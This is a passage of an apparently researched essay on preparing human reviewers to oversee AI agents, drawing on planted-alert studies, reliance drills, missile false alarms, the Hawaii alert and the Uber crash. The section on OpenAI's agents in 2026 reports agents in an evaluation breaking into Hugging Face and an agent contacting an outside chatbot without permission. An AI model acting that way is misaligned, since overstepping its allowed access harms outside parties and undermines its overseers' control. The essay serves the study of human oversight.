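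Chen and Howe tested this with volunteers, mostly undergraduates, and simplified images. In the first experiment, participants searched for a faint T on a noisy background and ignored similar Ls. A T appeared in 4 percent of the ordinary images. Adding catch trials, which were images with a planted T, raised the overall rate to 44 percent. Chen and Howe told participants about the planted targets and their purpose, because a hospital could not deceive its radiologists about this. Participants received feedback only on the catch trials and were scored only on the ordinary images.

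With catch trials, participants probably both found more real targets and made more false alarms. There was weak evidence that their sensitivity improved. They took an average of 23 seconds to decide that a target was absent, compared with 14 under double reading, so the planted targets seem to have made them search more thoroughly.

A second experiment used fuzzy discs as cancers and sharp-edged discs as harmless lumps, which were harder to tell apart. Participants again found more real targets, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20 percent. Sensitivity did not improve, and participants did not search for longer. Chen and Howe concluded that they could not recommend a clinical trial.

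The experiments were small, with seven pairs of first readers in each. The rules for confirming a suspected tumour also differed between the two arrangements, which may explain some of the extra false alarms. The experiments compared catch trials with double reading, so a single reader could still do better with catch trials than without them. For the reviewer's employer, the alternative to catch trials is often a single reader without them, since nobody may have time to read every alert twice. Still, the second experiment suggests that planted alerts will help least where harmless cases closely resemble real problems, as they often do in an agent's logs.

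Like bursts of practice, planted cases seem to help only with problems that resemble them. Chen and Howe describe an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for both a water bottle, which appeared in 44 percent of the images, and a gun, which appeared in 1 percent. Finding bottles did not help people find guns, although looking for a frequent tool did help them find a rare one.

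Paavola and Moore (2025), in *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes*, studied an even less similar test, inspired by a practice among lifeguards. Participants at the University of Iowa watched between 8 and 20 grey discs that kept fading and reappearing, and reported any disc that stayed faint for too long. These events had a probability of 25 percent for one group and 75 percent for another. A red circle also flashed occasionally. Half the participants had to report the flashes, and the others had no instructions about them.

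People missed more of the rarer events, as expected. Having to report the flashes narrowed the gap between rare and frequent events, but only because people now missed more of the frequent ones. Looking only at the gap would have made the flashes seem helpful. The results come from a conference abstract, and events with a probability of 25 percent are far more common than drownings or AI disasters. Still, the results are a reason to be wary of simple attention checks, because a reviewer who must press a button every ten minutes to prove she is awake could press it every time and still miss the stolen records.

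### Simulated phishing emails

Many office workers already receive planted tests in their email. Employers often send staff harmless imitations of phishing emails, which are deceptive messages meant to steal passwords or money. Anyone who clicks the link may see a short lesson about what they should have noticed.

Large field trials have found little benefit from these lessons. In "Phishing in Organizations" (2022), Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun followed employees of a large company for more than a year. The lessons did not make people more resistant to later tests, and may have made them more likely to fall for them. In "Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice" (2025), Ho and colleagues reported a randomised trial with thousands of employees at UC San Diego Health, a California hospital system. Trained employees failed later tests only slightly less often than untrained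 ones.

Both trials measured how people responded to more simulated emails, so they don't directly measure protection against real phishing, though they give little reason to expect much. They also tested lessons more than planted tests, since the comparison groups received simulated emails too. If just knowing that tests occur makes everyone more careful, these comparisons would not detect it.

Email users are also an imperfect stand-in for overseers. Spotting fraud interrupts their job of answering messages, whereas the reviewer's job is to look for trouble. A lesson that appears after a click reaches only the people who clicked, while the reviewer can get feedback on every planted alert. And an employee can pass a phishing test without opening the email, but a reviewer has to open alerts to catch real problems.

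Reporting a suspicious email is more like oversight, because the employee has to notice the problem and act on it. Lain and colleagues found that employees' reports could help a large company detect new phishing campaigns. The share of planted emails that staff report is a better measure of watchfulness than the share they click on.

### Reliance drills

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending phishing tests to AI advice. In a reliance drill, an investigator secretly puts a mistake into an AI system's output, either by editing it by hand or by instructing the AI to mislead, and watches whether the user follows it. In one example, GPT-4o Mini was told to give a false but convincing answer to a medical question. It attributed an unusual heart sound to a narrowed valve when the right answer was a hole between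 two chambers of the heart. Without that instruction, the model usually answered correctly.

Hunter and colleagues call a person over-reliant if they try to follow AI advice on a problem they would have solved better alone. A drill can therefore show over-reliance only if it uses a mistake the person could have caught. A doctor who would have blamed the valve without the AI's advice lacks knowledge, and telling them to trust the AI less would not provide it. If the reviewer misses a planted exchange between two agents, her employer needs to know whether she skipped the log or read it and saw nothing wrong.

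Their main example is a doctor who uses AI to draft replies to patients. About one draft in a thousand would contain a small but important medical error, planted as a drill. If the doctor tried to send it, the software would block the email and explain what had happened. Doctors who kept missing errors would first get a warning and later perhaps a course. A doctor who sends 20 emails a day would meet a drill about once every ten weeks. Across a whole hospital, the drills could reveal that many doctors had stopped reading the drafts. But they would be too rare to make errors seem common to any one doctor, and scoring an individual reliably would take years.

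Hunter and colleagues had no data on whether drills work, but proposed a trial. At least 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 difficult questions, some without AI, some with AI advice, and some with the same advice plus one or two drills followed by feedback. The drill questions would not count towards the score. The trial would test whether drilled students followed fewer of the AI's genuine mistakes, which is the effect an employer cares about, and whether they did worse overall, because they might start to reject good advice. It would last only an hour, so it could not show whether any effect would last through a month of correct advice.

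### Errors planted in an agent's output

Mitchell and colleagues propose similar tests for people who oversee AI agents. They call the planted errors canaries, and cite research on airport screening as a precedent. If an overseer misses one, the employer could give her a break, a different task or more training. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the tests do not depend on the overseer's own judgement of how alert she is, so they can still work when that judgement is failing.

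Employers should match the response to the strength of the evidence, and one miss is weak evidence. Suppose the reviewer misses 16 percent of planted errors when she is fresh and 50 percent when she is tired, and she is tired 10 percent of the time. After a single miss, the chance that she is tired is only about 26 percent. A break would still be sensible because it takes only ten minutes, but sending her back to the course would usually be a mistake.

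Two experiments from 2026 planted errors in the output of coding agents, although neither did so in people's ordinary jobs. Anthropic's study measured how paid testers responded to a planted dangerous command, and most approved it. Approval rates could not expose this weakness. However, each session had only one planted command, so the study could not show whether such commands keep people watchful.

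The study by Dissanayake and colleagues comes closer. Programmers fixed more of the agent's silent defects after learning which ones they had missed, though practice may explain some of the gain. All the silent defects were planted, so the study cannot show whether the programmers got better at finding the agent's own mistakes.

An employer could test this by giving planted alerts to a random half of its reviewers and comparing how many genuine problems each half caught. Genuine problems are so rare that the comparison might take years. The employer could instead test both halves with a second, different set of planted alerts, as the airport did when it used covert tests to check its planted images.

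### Tests that look like tests

Planted tests lose much of their value if people can recognise them. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 airport officers rate 600 planted images. The officers judged that 34 percent had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scene. In some, the weapon appeared to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, while others had no visible flaw but showed an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. Problems were more common when the weapon appeared among loose items in a tray (65 percent) than in a bag (8 percent).

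Riz à Porta and colleagues think the system still serves its purpose, because officers found about two-thirds of the images realistic. But they warn that officers might start looking for flaws in the images instead of for weapons. Looking for flaws would raise officers' test scores but make them worse at the job.

People can also memorise the tests. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied used two collections, each with about 1,000 images showing roughly 250 objects from four angles. An average officer saw 345 planted images in half a year, so officers must have seen many of the objects more than once. Scores rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether officers had become better at finding weapons or more familiar with the images. They recommend replacing the images that officers find most easily once the average score approaches 90 percent.

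People could recognize a planted alert about an AI agent from a server name that doesn't exist or a log that is tidier than usual. Trainers could avoid some of these clues by adapting the logs of real incidents. They could also ask experienced reviewers to sort a mixture of planted and genuine problems. If the reviewers can't tell them apart, people at work probably can't either. Airports can similarly X-ray whole bags with weapons inside and remove the unconvincing images before screeners see them at work. With whole-bag images, they can also plant harmless cases and measure false alarms, which they can't do by adding the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a passenger's bag.

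### False alarms and real alerts mistaken for tests

If planted alerts make the reviewer more willing to report a problem, she will also stop more harmless jobs. In the earlier calculation, when 5 percent of her alerts are planted problems, she catches about three of the ten real problems each year instead of almost none, but she also stops about 67 harmless jobs instead of almost none. That is about 22 harmless jobs stopped for each additional real problem caught. This would be an excellent trade if a missed problem does as much harm as 999 false alarms, but a bad one if it does only as much harm as five.

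Planted alerts could also teach her to assume that every convincing problem is a test. To reach 5 percent, her employer would have to add about 525 planted problems a year to the ten real ones. When she saw clear evidence of a stolen database, there would be about a 98 percent chance that it was a test. If she relaxed as a result, the planted alerts would have trained her to ignore the most important ones.

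Her employer can reduce this risk by requiring the same first action for every suspicious alert and telling her which alerts were tests only after she has acted. Pausing an agent takes a few seconds, so she loses little by treating each alert as real. But if the response is slow or unpopular, such as waking a manager at night, she will be tempted to guess whether the alert is a test before acting.

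The message that follows can also mislead her. Buser and colleagues cite an earlier warning by Schwaninger that officers may assume a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no planted weapon. When the reviewer stops a job and learns that it wasn't a test, the job has a real problem only about once in 22 times. She could easily start to read "not a test" as "false alarm". But she should investigate these cases most carefully, since they include every real problem she has caught. Buser and colleagues recommend frequent covert tests alongside planted images, so that officers still expect a threat after the system tells them that no weapon was planted. An employer could do the same by sometimes withholding the message until a colleague has checked the case.

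### Harm from the tests themselves

If nobody catches a planted error, a doctor might send a patient the wrong advice, or a reviewer might approve a dangerous command that then runs. Hunter and colleagues say that investigators must be confident they can stop a drill before it causes serious harm, and should be less confident of this when decisions are urgent or irreversible. They would allow doctors to suspend drills during an emergency. In some settings, such as the command of nuclear weapons, they rule out live drills and recommend long exercises in a separate training environment, which are safer but less realistic.

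With AI agents, an employer can avoid much of the danger by changing only what the overseer sees. The screen might show a command to delete the backups when no such command exists, so nothing happens whether she approves or refuses it. But she may still be reading a planted log during the four minutes when she could have stopped a real deletion, and a colleague might see the planted alert and shut down a healthy system. If the developer trains the agent on overseers' approvals, somebody has to remove the planted cases first, or the agent may learn from deliberately wrong commands. Two planted alerts each working day, at ten minutes each, would also take up about 83 hours of the overseer's time a year.

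Workers may also object to an employer that tries to trick them. Hunter and colleagues worry that drills could make employees anxious, and that some might avoid the tests by using AI tools their employer does not monitor. They recommend explaining the purpose after each drill and starting with mild responses. Telling workers that tests take place, without saying when, would be more honest. Airport officers already know that their system tests them.

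Mitchell and colleagues call such monitoring workplace surveillance and warn that employers could reuse the results to evaluate staff. They also cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. Some airports reward or penalise officers for their scores on planted images, which gives officers a reason to learn what the fakes look like.

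Yin and colleagues propose paying workers for each planted error they correct, but this has the same problem, because workers may look only for the kinds of errors that pay. An employer who mainly wants to know whether reviewers are attentive could avoid much of this by reporting results for the whole team and keeping individual scores from managers. An employer who wants to motivate each reviewer has to link the tests to individuals, and then needs planted errors varied enough that reading the logs is the easiest way to find them.

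## What did trained people do when real alerts came?

Planted alerts show how people handle invented problems. Official records also describe a few cases in which trained people received a warning at work and had to decide whether a disaster was under way. Most of these warnings were false, so the cases are better evidence about false alarms than about misses.

### Exercise data on live missile displays

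On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a mass Soviet launch. The launch was part of a test scenario that had got into the live warning system. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) forwarded an explanation that Secretary of Defense Harold Brown had written for President Carter. Brown wrote that the staff could not immediately tell that the attack was artificial, so they began the procedures for a real one.

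Officers at other command posts received some data straight from the sensors, and within a minute they noticed signs that did not fit an attack. The warning satellites were working normally but showed no launches. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars detected none. Less than six minutes after the first alarm, senior officers on a conference call decided that the attack was not real. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts NORAD's assessment eight minutes after the test data appeared.

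Ten fighters took off before anyone had settled whether the alert was real, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). So did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though without the president on board. Brown assured Carter that no nuclear forces had gone to a higher alert, but also wrote that officials were reviewing the procedures for launching these aircraft.

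Whether six or eight minutes is fast enough depends on the deadline. In a memoir quoted by the National Security Archive, former CIA director Robert Gates describes a night when President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, heard by telephone that a vast attack was under way. Brzezinski believed the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He was a minute from calling Carter when he learned that other warning systems showed no attack. Gates had the story second-hand, and his account may mix details from more than one alarm. But if the three-to-seven-minute deadline is right, the staff had almost no time to spare.

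Newspapers reported that someone had loaded an exercise tape by mistake. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion, because nobody could explain how the test data reached the live display. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, wrote that months of testing had failed to reproduce the exact fault, and that the cause could have been human error, computer error or both. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, says NORAD then built a separate test site for $16 million. Planted alerts could also be mistaken for real ones if they reach the wrong screen.

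### Daily practice at dismissing warnings

Brown praised the staff's judgement but did not describe their training. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), does show how much practice they got on the job. Between January 1979 and June 1980, the command posts held 3,703 routine conferences to compare their data (about seven a day) and another 147 about detections that might have threatened North America (about one every four days). Only four events led to the next level of conference, which brought in more senior officers. None reached the last level, which would have brought in the president.

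The staff therefore had far more practice with ambiguous data than the hypothetical reviewer would get from a three-day course, and they got it on live equipment. But none of the 147 possible threats turned out to be an attack, so an officer who dismissed every one without looking would have been right every time. The record is good evidence that the staff could resist a false warning, but not that they would have recognized a real attack.

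Hart and Goldwater saw this difficulty in two more false alarms, on 3 and 6 June 1980, which investigators traced to a faulty chip. On 3 June, a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two incoming missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed more. Staff called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The duty controller still ordered bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines.

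Within minutes, all the command posts concluded that the data were wrong. The sensors showed no missiles, the numbers didn't follow a pattern that an attack would produce, and they differed between command posts. Starting the engines had protected the bombers while people checked.

A command aircraft in the Pacific took off even after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. Hart and Goldwater describe an air of confusion. They ask, but do not answer, whether the controllers could have dealt with a real attack that began amid stray data, whether checklists can cover every scenario, and whether the controllers' training gave them the right balance between following a checklist and using their judgement.

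Strategic Air Command afterwards told its duty officers that under most conditions they should compare NORAD's data with the sensors' own before alerting the crews. This gives the officers better evidence, which can prevent false alarms without making them more likely to doubt a real warning that the sensors confirm. But the comparison takes time, and they would have very little if submarines had launched missiles from near the coast.

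### Petrov's decision

Early on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a bunker near Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for the flare of a rocket.

The public account rests mainly on interviews Petrov gave years later, including one with the *Washington Post* in 1999 and one with the BBC in 2013. He decided in about five minutes. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new satellite system. He had little independent evidence, because ground radar would detect missiles only later in their flight. He told the BBC that he was never absolutely sure, and that he relaxed only after 23 minutes had passed and nothing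 had happened.

Petrov also told the BBC that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education. His colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to give and obey orders, and he believed that any of them would have reported an attack. If he was right, the team's usual training made the wrong response more likely, and it was avoided because Petrov was the one on duty. But this is one man's opinion of colleagues who never faced the same alert.

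Petrov's reasoning was sensible, but the outcome does not show that it was reliable. The same reasoning would have led him to dismiss a real attack if the United States had fired only five missiles, or if the satellites had detected only the first five of many. His case therefore does not prove that a human should have the last word over a machine, though people often cite it as proof.

### A drill taken for an attack

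The Hawaii Emergency Management Agency regularly ran missile drills without telling its warning officers in advance, to make the drills more like a real emergency, according to preliminary findings from the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) presented in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018). Civil Beat's *Botched Hawaii Missile Alert Prompts Advice On Alert Drills* (2018) reports that the agency ran six in the eight days before 13 January 2018.

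That morning, the supervisor of the night shift played a recorded call to three officers who had just come on duty. The recording began and ended with the word "exercise" repeated three times. In between, it departed from the agency's script and included the sentence "this is not a drill". Other officers in the room understood that it was an exercise, but one officer said afterwards that he had heard only "this is not a drill". He selected the template for a live alert, clicked "yes" at the confirmation prompt, and warned the whole state of an incoming missile.

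| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:05 | The night supervisor starts the drill |
| 8:07 | The officer sends the live alert |
| 8:08 | His own phone sounds, and the watch centre learns that the alert is public |
| 8:12 | The agency stops the alert from being rebroadcast |
| 8:20 | The agency posts on social media that there is no threat |
| 8:27 | Staff meet to discuss how to send a correction |
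| 8:45 | The agency sends the correction to phones and broadcasters |

The officer would have scored well on a test that measured only response time. He sent the alert within about two minutes, and the head of the agency told reporters that a real attack would leave 12 to 14 minutes of warning, according to CBS News' *Hawaii missile alert*. Wiley notes that the officer refused to speak to the FCC, so its investigators could not rule out that he knew about the drill and sent the live alert by accident. The FCC nonetheless accepted in its final report that he had believed the threat was real, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*.

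This officer mistook a drill for a real attack, although frequent drills might be expected to make people assume that the next alarm is another drill. The FCC concluded that the frequent drills, combined with weak safeguards, had made a false alert more likely. In Hawaii, no second officer had to approve the alert, and the software showed the same confirmation prompt before sending a test as before sending a real warning. The frequency of drills may have mattered partly because each drill is another chance to make a mistake. If an officer mistook one drill in a thousand for a real attack, an agency that ran six drills every eight days would have about a one in four chance of a mix-up within a year.

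The officer's managers probably had some warning about him. A state inquiry found that he had confused drills with real events at least twice, according to Civil Beat's *Hawaii Fires Man Who Sent Out False Missile Alert* (2018). Repeated drills can identify people unsuited to a post, but this helps only if someone acts on the results.

The agency corrected the alert much more slowly than it had sent it. When another official told the officer to cancel it, he sat without responding until somebody took over his mouse. The staff had practised sending alerts for months, but the agency had never planned for a false one and had no procedure for correcting it. The first authoritative denial came after 13 minutes, over social media, according to the FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*. The correction to phones took 38 minutes. Congested telephone lines and checking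 the type of message with federal officials took up some of that time, so lack of practice does not explain the whole delay. But the contrast suggests that practising one step of a response can fail to prepare people for the next. The reviewer could learn to stop an agent in seconds and still not know how to restart the hospital system that depended on it.

Afterwards, the agency suspended its missile drills while it investigated. It also began requiring two officers for every alert or test, and wrote a template for correcting false alerts. The FCC advised agencies not to say "this is not a drill" during drills. Using the phrase makes a drill more realistic, but it removes the one cue that lets people tell a drill from a real alert.

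### A test driver in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The car was driving itself, with a test driver behind the wheel to take over if it failed. The official report, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), rules out the driver's experience and her knowledge of the automated system as factors in the crash, so her failure did not come from lacking the facts a course usually teaches.

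The driver received no useful alert. The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 110 metres away, but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had designed the system to leave emergency braking to the driver. According to *Blind Spot*, the car alerted the driver only about 0.2 seconds before it hit the pedestrian. The driver had been looking down at the centre console, where she kept her phone. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

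The car had been driving itself for only 19 minutes, and the NTSB found that the driver's phone had distracted her throughout the trip, so this does not look like the vigilance decrement. The NTSB attributes her distraction to automation complacency. That is plausible because she was on her second lap of an established test route, but it is an inference about one person's state of mind, and she might also have looked at her phone in an ordinary car.

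A practice session on a closed track could easily have missed the problem, because a driver who expects someone to step into the road will watch the road. Uber needed to observe drivers on uneventful trips. It had a camera pointing at the driver, but the NTSB found its oversight of drivers ineffective. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had also cut each test car's crew from two people to one (Fortune, 2019), so the driver had no colleague beside her who could have told her to put the phone away.

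Uber's technical changes after the crash made the driver's attention less critical, and could have saved the pedestrian even if the driver had never looked up. Uber let the car's built-in collision warning and emergency braking work while the automated system was driving. According to Fortune, it also told the NTSB that its new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

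### OpenAI's agents in 2026

Few incidents with AI agents have left a public timeline of what people noticed and when. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to its August report on the incident, OpenAI established on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, and then moved to contain them. OpenAI made the connection a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

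METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One person could not have read them all as they appeared, so an overseer would have needed a monitor to pick out the few that mattered.

OpenAI acted sooner in September than in July. On 20 September, an agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot without permission, and OpenAI stopped the run. The Press Trust of India reported this from OpenAI's own account, which the company had published by 25 September. The date alone doesn't show whether staff took minutes or hours to stop the run, or whether a person or a program noticed first. OpenAI may have responded faster because it was more watchful after July, or because this event was easier to see.

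These dates also don't show how the staff had trained, so neither incident is evidence for or against any particular way of preparing people. The incidents do suggest that investigators should record when the first alert appeared, who opened it, what that person concluded and what exercises they had done before, as well as when the attack began and ended. Outsiders would need these details to judge the overseers.

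### What a case can show

A single well-documented case can refute a claim that something never happens. The Hawaii alert shows that an officer with plenty of recent practice can mistake a drill for an attack, even when colleagues beside him do not. Petrov's decision shows that a person can reject a machine's warning under great pressure. Cases also show what led to a failure, such as a confirmation question that looks the same for a test and a real alert. An experiment about attention would not have uncovered that kind of cause.

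Cases cannot show how often people succeed or fail, because investigators choose what to write about. The NTSB, for example, has nothing to investigate when a test driver looks up and brakes in time. Suppose people handled 900 of 1,000 serious alerts correctly, and investigators published reports on half of the failures and one percent of the successes. Readers would find 50 failures and 9 successes, and might conclude that people respond correctly about 15 percent of the time, when the true figure is 90 percent.

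Successful responses are occasionally recorded. In March 1980, four months after a far more famous false alarm, Soviet forces launched missiles from the area of the Kuril Islands, north of Japan. The possible path of one appeared to include Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Officers called a threat conference and ended it five minutes later, after establishing that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, told Brzezinski that the procedures had worked well within the White House. Because the launches were real, the officers had to judge where the missiles were going, not just look for a computer fault.

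Unusually, the missile warning system has a count of its alerts as well as a few stories. None of the 147 possible threats in 18 months led to a missile attack conference. If each had the same independent chance of going that far by mistake, that chance was probably below about 2 percent. Even a 1 percent chance would be alarming, because it would mean about one such mistake a year.

Favourable circumstances can also make a success look more repeatable than it is. According to the National Security Archive's summary, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that officials might have reacted more dangerously to the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time or the two countries had been in a crisis. Petrov judged his alarm correctly at a tense time, less than four weeks after Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner. But his is a single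 case, and by his own account he was not typical of the officers trained for his post.

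## Which training designs could close the gap, and how could they be tested?

Practice differs from the job in how often real problems appear, how serious the consequences of a mistake are, whether people expect a problem and how familiar the problem looks. The table lists the training designs aimed at each difference.

| At work | Design aimed at the difference | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
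| Real problems are rare | Bursts of frequent targets with feedback; planted alerts | Good in laboratories, though false alarms often rise too; weak at work |
| Mistakes do harm | Stress exposure training | Moderate for mild pressure; none for catastrophic stakes |
| Nobody announces the problem | Unpredictable practice; a first action fixed in advance | Suggestive, from small studies and other kinds of work |
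| The problem is unfamiliar | Varied practice; seeing the system fail in training | Promising when the new problem resembles the practice; weak otherwise |

### Practising under stress

In *Stress Exposure Training*, Driskell and Johnston divide the method into three phases. Trainees first learn how stress is likely to feel and what mistakes it tends to cause. They then practise skills for coping with it, such as returning their attention to the task after an interruption. Finally, they use those skills while the trainer gradually adds pressure. In this last phase, the hypothetical reviewer might have four minutes to read logs while a colleague telephones to ask why his job has stopped.

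Pressure has to come late in training because it can interfere with learning the basic skill, and trainees who fail repeatedly may lose confidence. But practice without pressure may not be enough. Driskell and Johnston cite a 1984 experiment by Zakay and Wooler in which training without time pressure improved people's decisions only when they had plenty of time.

The method grew out of stress inoculation training, a treatment for phobias. *The Effect of Stress Inoculation Training on Anxiety and Performance* (Saunders, Driskell and colleagues, 1996) pooled 37 studies of it, with 1,837 participants. Training correlated at 0.51 with lower performance anxiety but only 0.30 with better performance, a gain of roughly 0.6 standard deviations. People who acted out the stressful situation improved their performance more than people who only imagined it (0.48 compared with 0.16), although imagining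 it reduced performance anxiety more. A course could therefore leave the reviewer much calmer without improving her decisions much, so her employer shouldn't judge it by how confident she feels.

Only 11 of the 70 comparisons measured performance, and only one of those took place outside a laboratory. A later meta-analysis, *Pressure Training for Performance Domains*, found a similar gain of 0.67 standard deviations after excluding an outlier. It called for tests of how long the benefit lasts and for measurements in real situations.

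*Stress Training Improves Performance During a Stressful Flight* (McClernon, McCauley and colleagues, 2011) tested the method in a real aircraft. Thirty people with no flying experience learned to use a flight simulator. Half also learned ways to cope with stress and then practised with one foot in icy water. All 30 then flew a small plane by its instruments, with an instructor beside them. The stress-trained group flew more smoothly and got higher ratings from instructors who did not know which training they had received. They reported as much stress as the others, so the training apparently helped them work under stress without making them feel calmer. The flight took place soon after the training, so the results don't show how much they would have remembered a month later.

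Trainers can't recreate every pressure that the reviewer might face. Driskell, Johnston and Salas (2001), in *Does stress training generalize to novel settings?*, tested whether the benefits of stress training carry over to new stressors and tasks. In one experiment, some people trained under noise and then worked under time pressure, while others did the reverse. In a second, people switched to a new task. The benefits persisted in both, though people may also have improved because they had done similar tasks before. The result is some evidence that practice against a clock would help the reviewer handle an angry telephone call, but much weaker evidence that it would help her cope with knowing that a hospital could lose its records.

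Police trainers can get closer to real danger. *Facing the fear*, a review of pressure training, describes a study by Oudejans in which 17 officers practised shooting for three one-hour sessions. Some practised against an opponent who fired back with painful soap cartridges, and the rest shot at cardboard targets. Before training, both groups shot worse when someone fired back. Afterwards, only the group that had practised on cardboard still shot worse under fire. "Training With Anxiety" (2011), a similar study of 27 officers by Nieuwenhuys and Oudejans, found that the benefit was still present four months later.

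These studies measured how accurately officers shot, but the reviewer's main difficulty is deciding whether to act at all. The officers also knew when the threat would begin, so the studies don't show whether they would have recognised a threat when they weren't expecting one. *Shoot or Don't Shoot?* is more relevant to the reviewer because it found that teaching police cadets where to look improved their decisions about whether to fire live ammunition. She might likewise gain more from learning which part of a log to read first than from learning to stay calm.

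### How quickly skills fade

A skill can fade long before anyone needs it. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues pooled 53 studies in "Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention" (1998) and found that performance fell by about 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice. After a drop that large, the average person does worse than about 92 percent of people did at the end of training. Skill at mental tasks faded more than skill at physical ones.

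Emergency medicine shows the same difference between simple and complex skills. In "Evaluation of Staff's Retention of ACLS and BLS Skills" (2008), Smith, Gilcreast and Pierce found that 63 percent of nurses passed a test of basic life support three months after training, and 58 percent passed after a year. For advanced life support, which also requires choosing the right treatment, the pass rates were 30 and 14 percent. The reviewer might remember how to pause an agent long after forgetting how to work out what it did.

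In "The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit" (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues found a similar pattern in 16 airline pilots. The pilots' instrument scanning and control of the aircraft were mostly intact, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising instrument failures.

Continuing to practise a skill after first getting it right slows forgetting. Driskell and Johnston describe soldiers who kept practising how to take apart and reassemble a machine gun after they had learned to do it. Eight weeks later, they made 65 percent fewer errors than soldiers without the extra practice. But this kind of drill can make people repeat a response when it is no longer correct, so it suits a simple, safe action such as pausing an agent better than it suits diagnosis.

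Frequent refreshers can also help. In "Optimal Training Frequency for Acquisition and Retention of High-Quality CPR Skills" (2019), Anderson and colleagues randomly assigned nurses to practise cardiopulmonary resuscitation every 1, 3, 6 or 12 months. After a year, 58 percent of the monthly group performed it excellently, compared with 26, 21 and 15 percent of the 3-, 6- and 12-month groups. Only 26 nurses completed the monthly schedule, and they may have been unusually diligent, so the true advantage could be smaller.

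Refreshers can be simple. Kourtellis, Staes and Bruzek (2025), in *Web-based Simulator Training and Skill Transfer*, reviewed research on simple simulators for American railways. One study they cite found that a simpler simulator initially allowed about four times as many practice attempts as a realistic one in the same time. They also report that nursing students retained basic life-support knowledge for six months after simple simulations. This is more encouraging than the nurses' test results, but knowing the steps is easier than performing them. They also warn that routine simulator practice can create a false feeling of safety, and recommend including unexpected events.

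If these findings carry over to AI oversight, an annual course is too infrequent. Reviewers could reasonably start with a few minutes of practice each month at pausing agents and tracing their actions, with an unfamiliar case every few months. They would also need a refresher whenever the agents or the monitor change, because even training they remember well could be outdated.

### Rules fixed in advance

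An employer can choose the reviewer's first action beforehand so that she has less to work out in an emergency. Gaube and colleagues note that an organisation can set interventions by policy or leave overseers to decide on the spot. One possible policy is to have the reviewer pause the agent before investigating, and to let her act without finding a manager.

People often follow through better when they have decided in advance what to do and when. Gollwitzer and Sheeran pooled 94 tests of such "if-then" plans in "Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement" (2006) and found an average benefit of 0.65 standard deviations. The plans mostly concerned personal goals, such as exercising, so the result is only indirect evidence about emergencies.

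People need a rule for which instruction to follow when two conflict, as a 2002 air collision shows. Two aircraft were approaching each other over Überlingen, Germany, when an air traffic controller told one crew to descend. They then received an automatic collision warning to climb but kept descending. The other crew descended too, following their own warning, and the aircraft collided, killing 71 people. Under international rules, pilots must now follow the warning even if a controller says otherwise.

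Even trained pilots do not always respond to these warnings as the designers expected. "The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System" (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) used radar recordings to examine how pilots responded when the system told them to climb. Only 13 percent of responses were as prompt and strong as the designers had assumed. Another 63 percent were in the right direction but slower or weaker, and 24 percent were in the opposite direction. Some of those pilots may have seen the other aircraft, so departing from the rule was not necessarily a mistake. Still, an employer should measure how often reviewers follow a rule before relying on it.

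A rule that favours pausing causes more false stops. Suppose the reviewer has a d′ of 2 and sees 10,000 alerts a year, ten of them real, and each pause delays a job by five minutes. The table shows how her results change as she pauses on weaker evidence.

| When she pauses an agent | Real problems paused, of 10 | Harmless jobs paused | Hours of delay a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence is above the midpoint | 8.4 | 1,585 | 132 |
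| Evidence is no more than one standard deviation below the midpoint, or stronger | 9.8 | 4,995 | 416 |
| Every alert | 10 | 9,990 | 833 |

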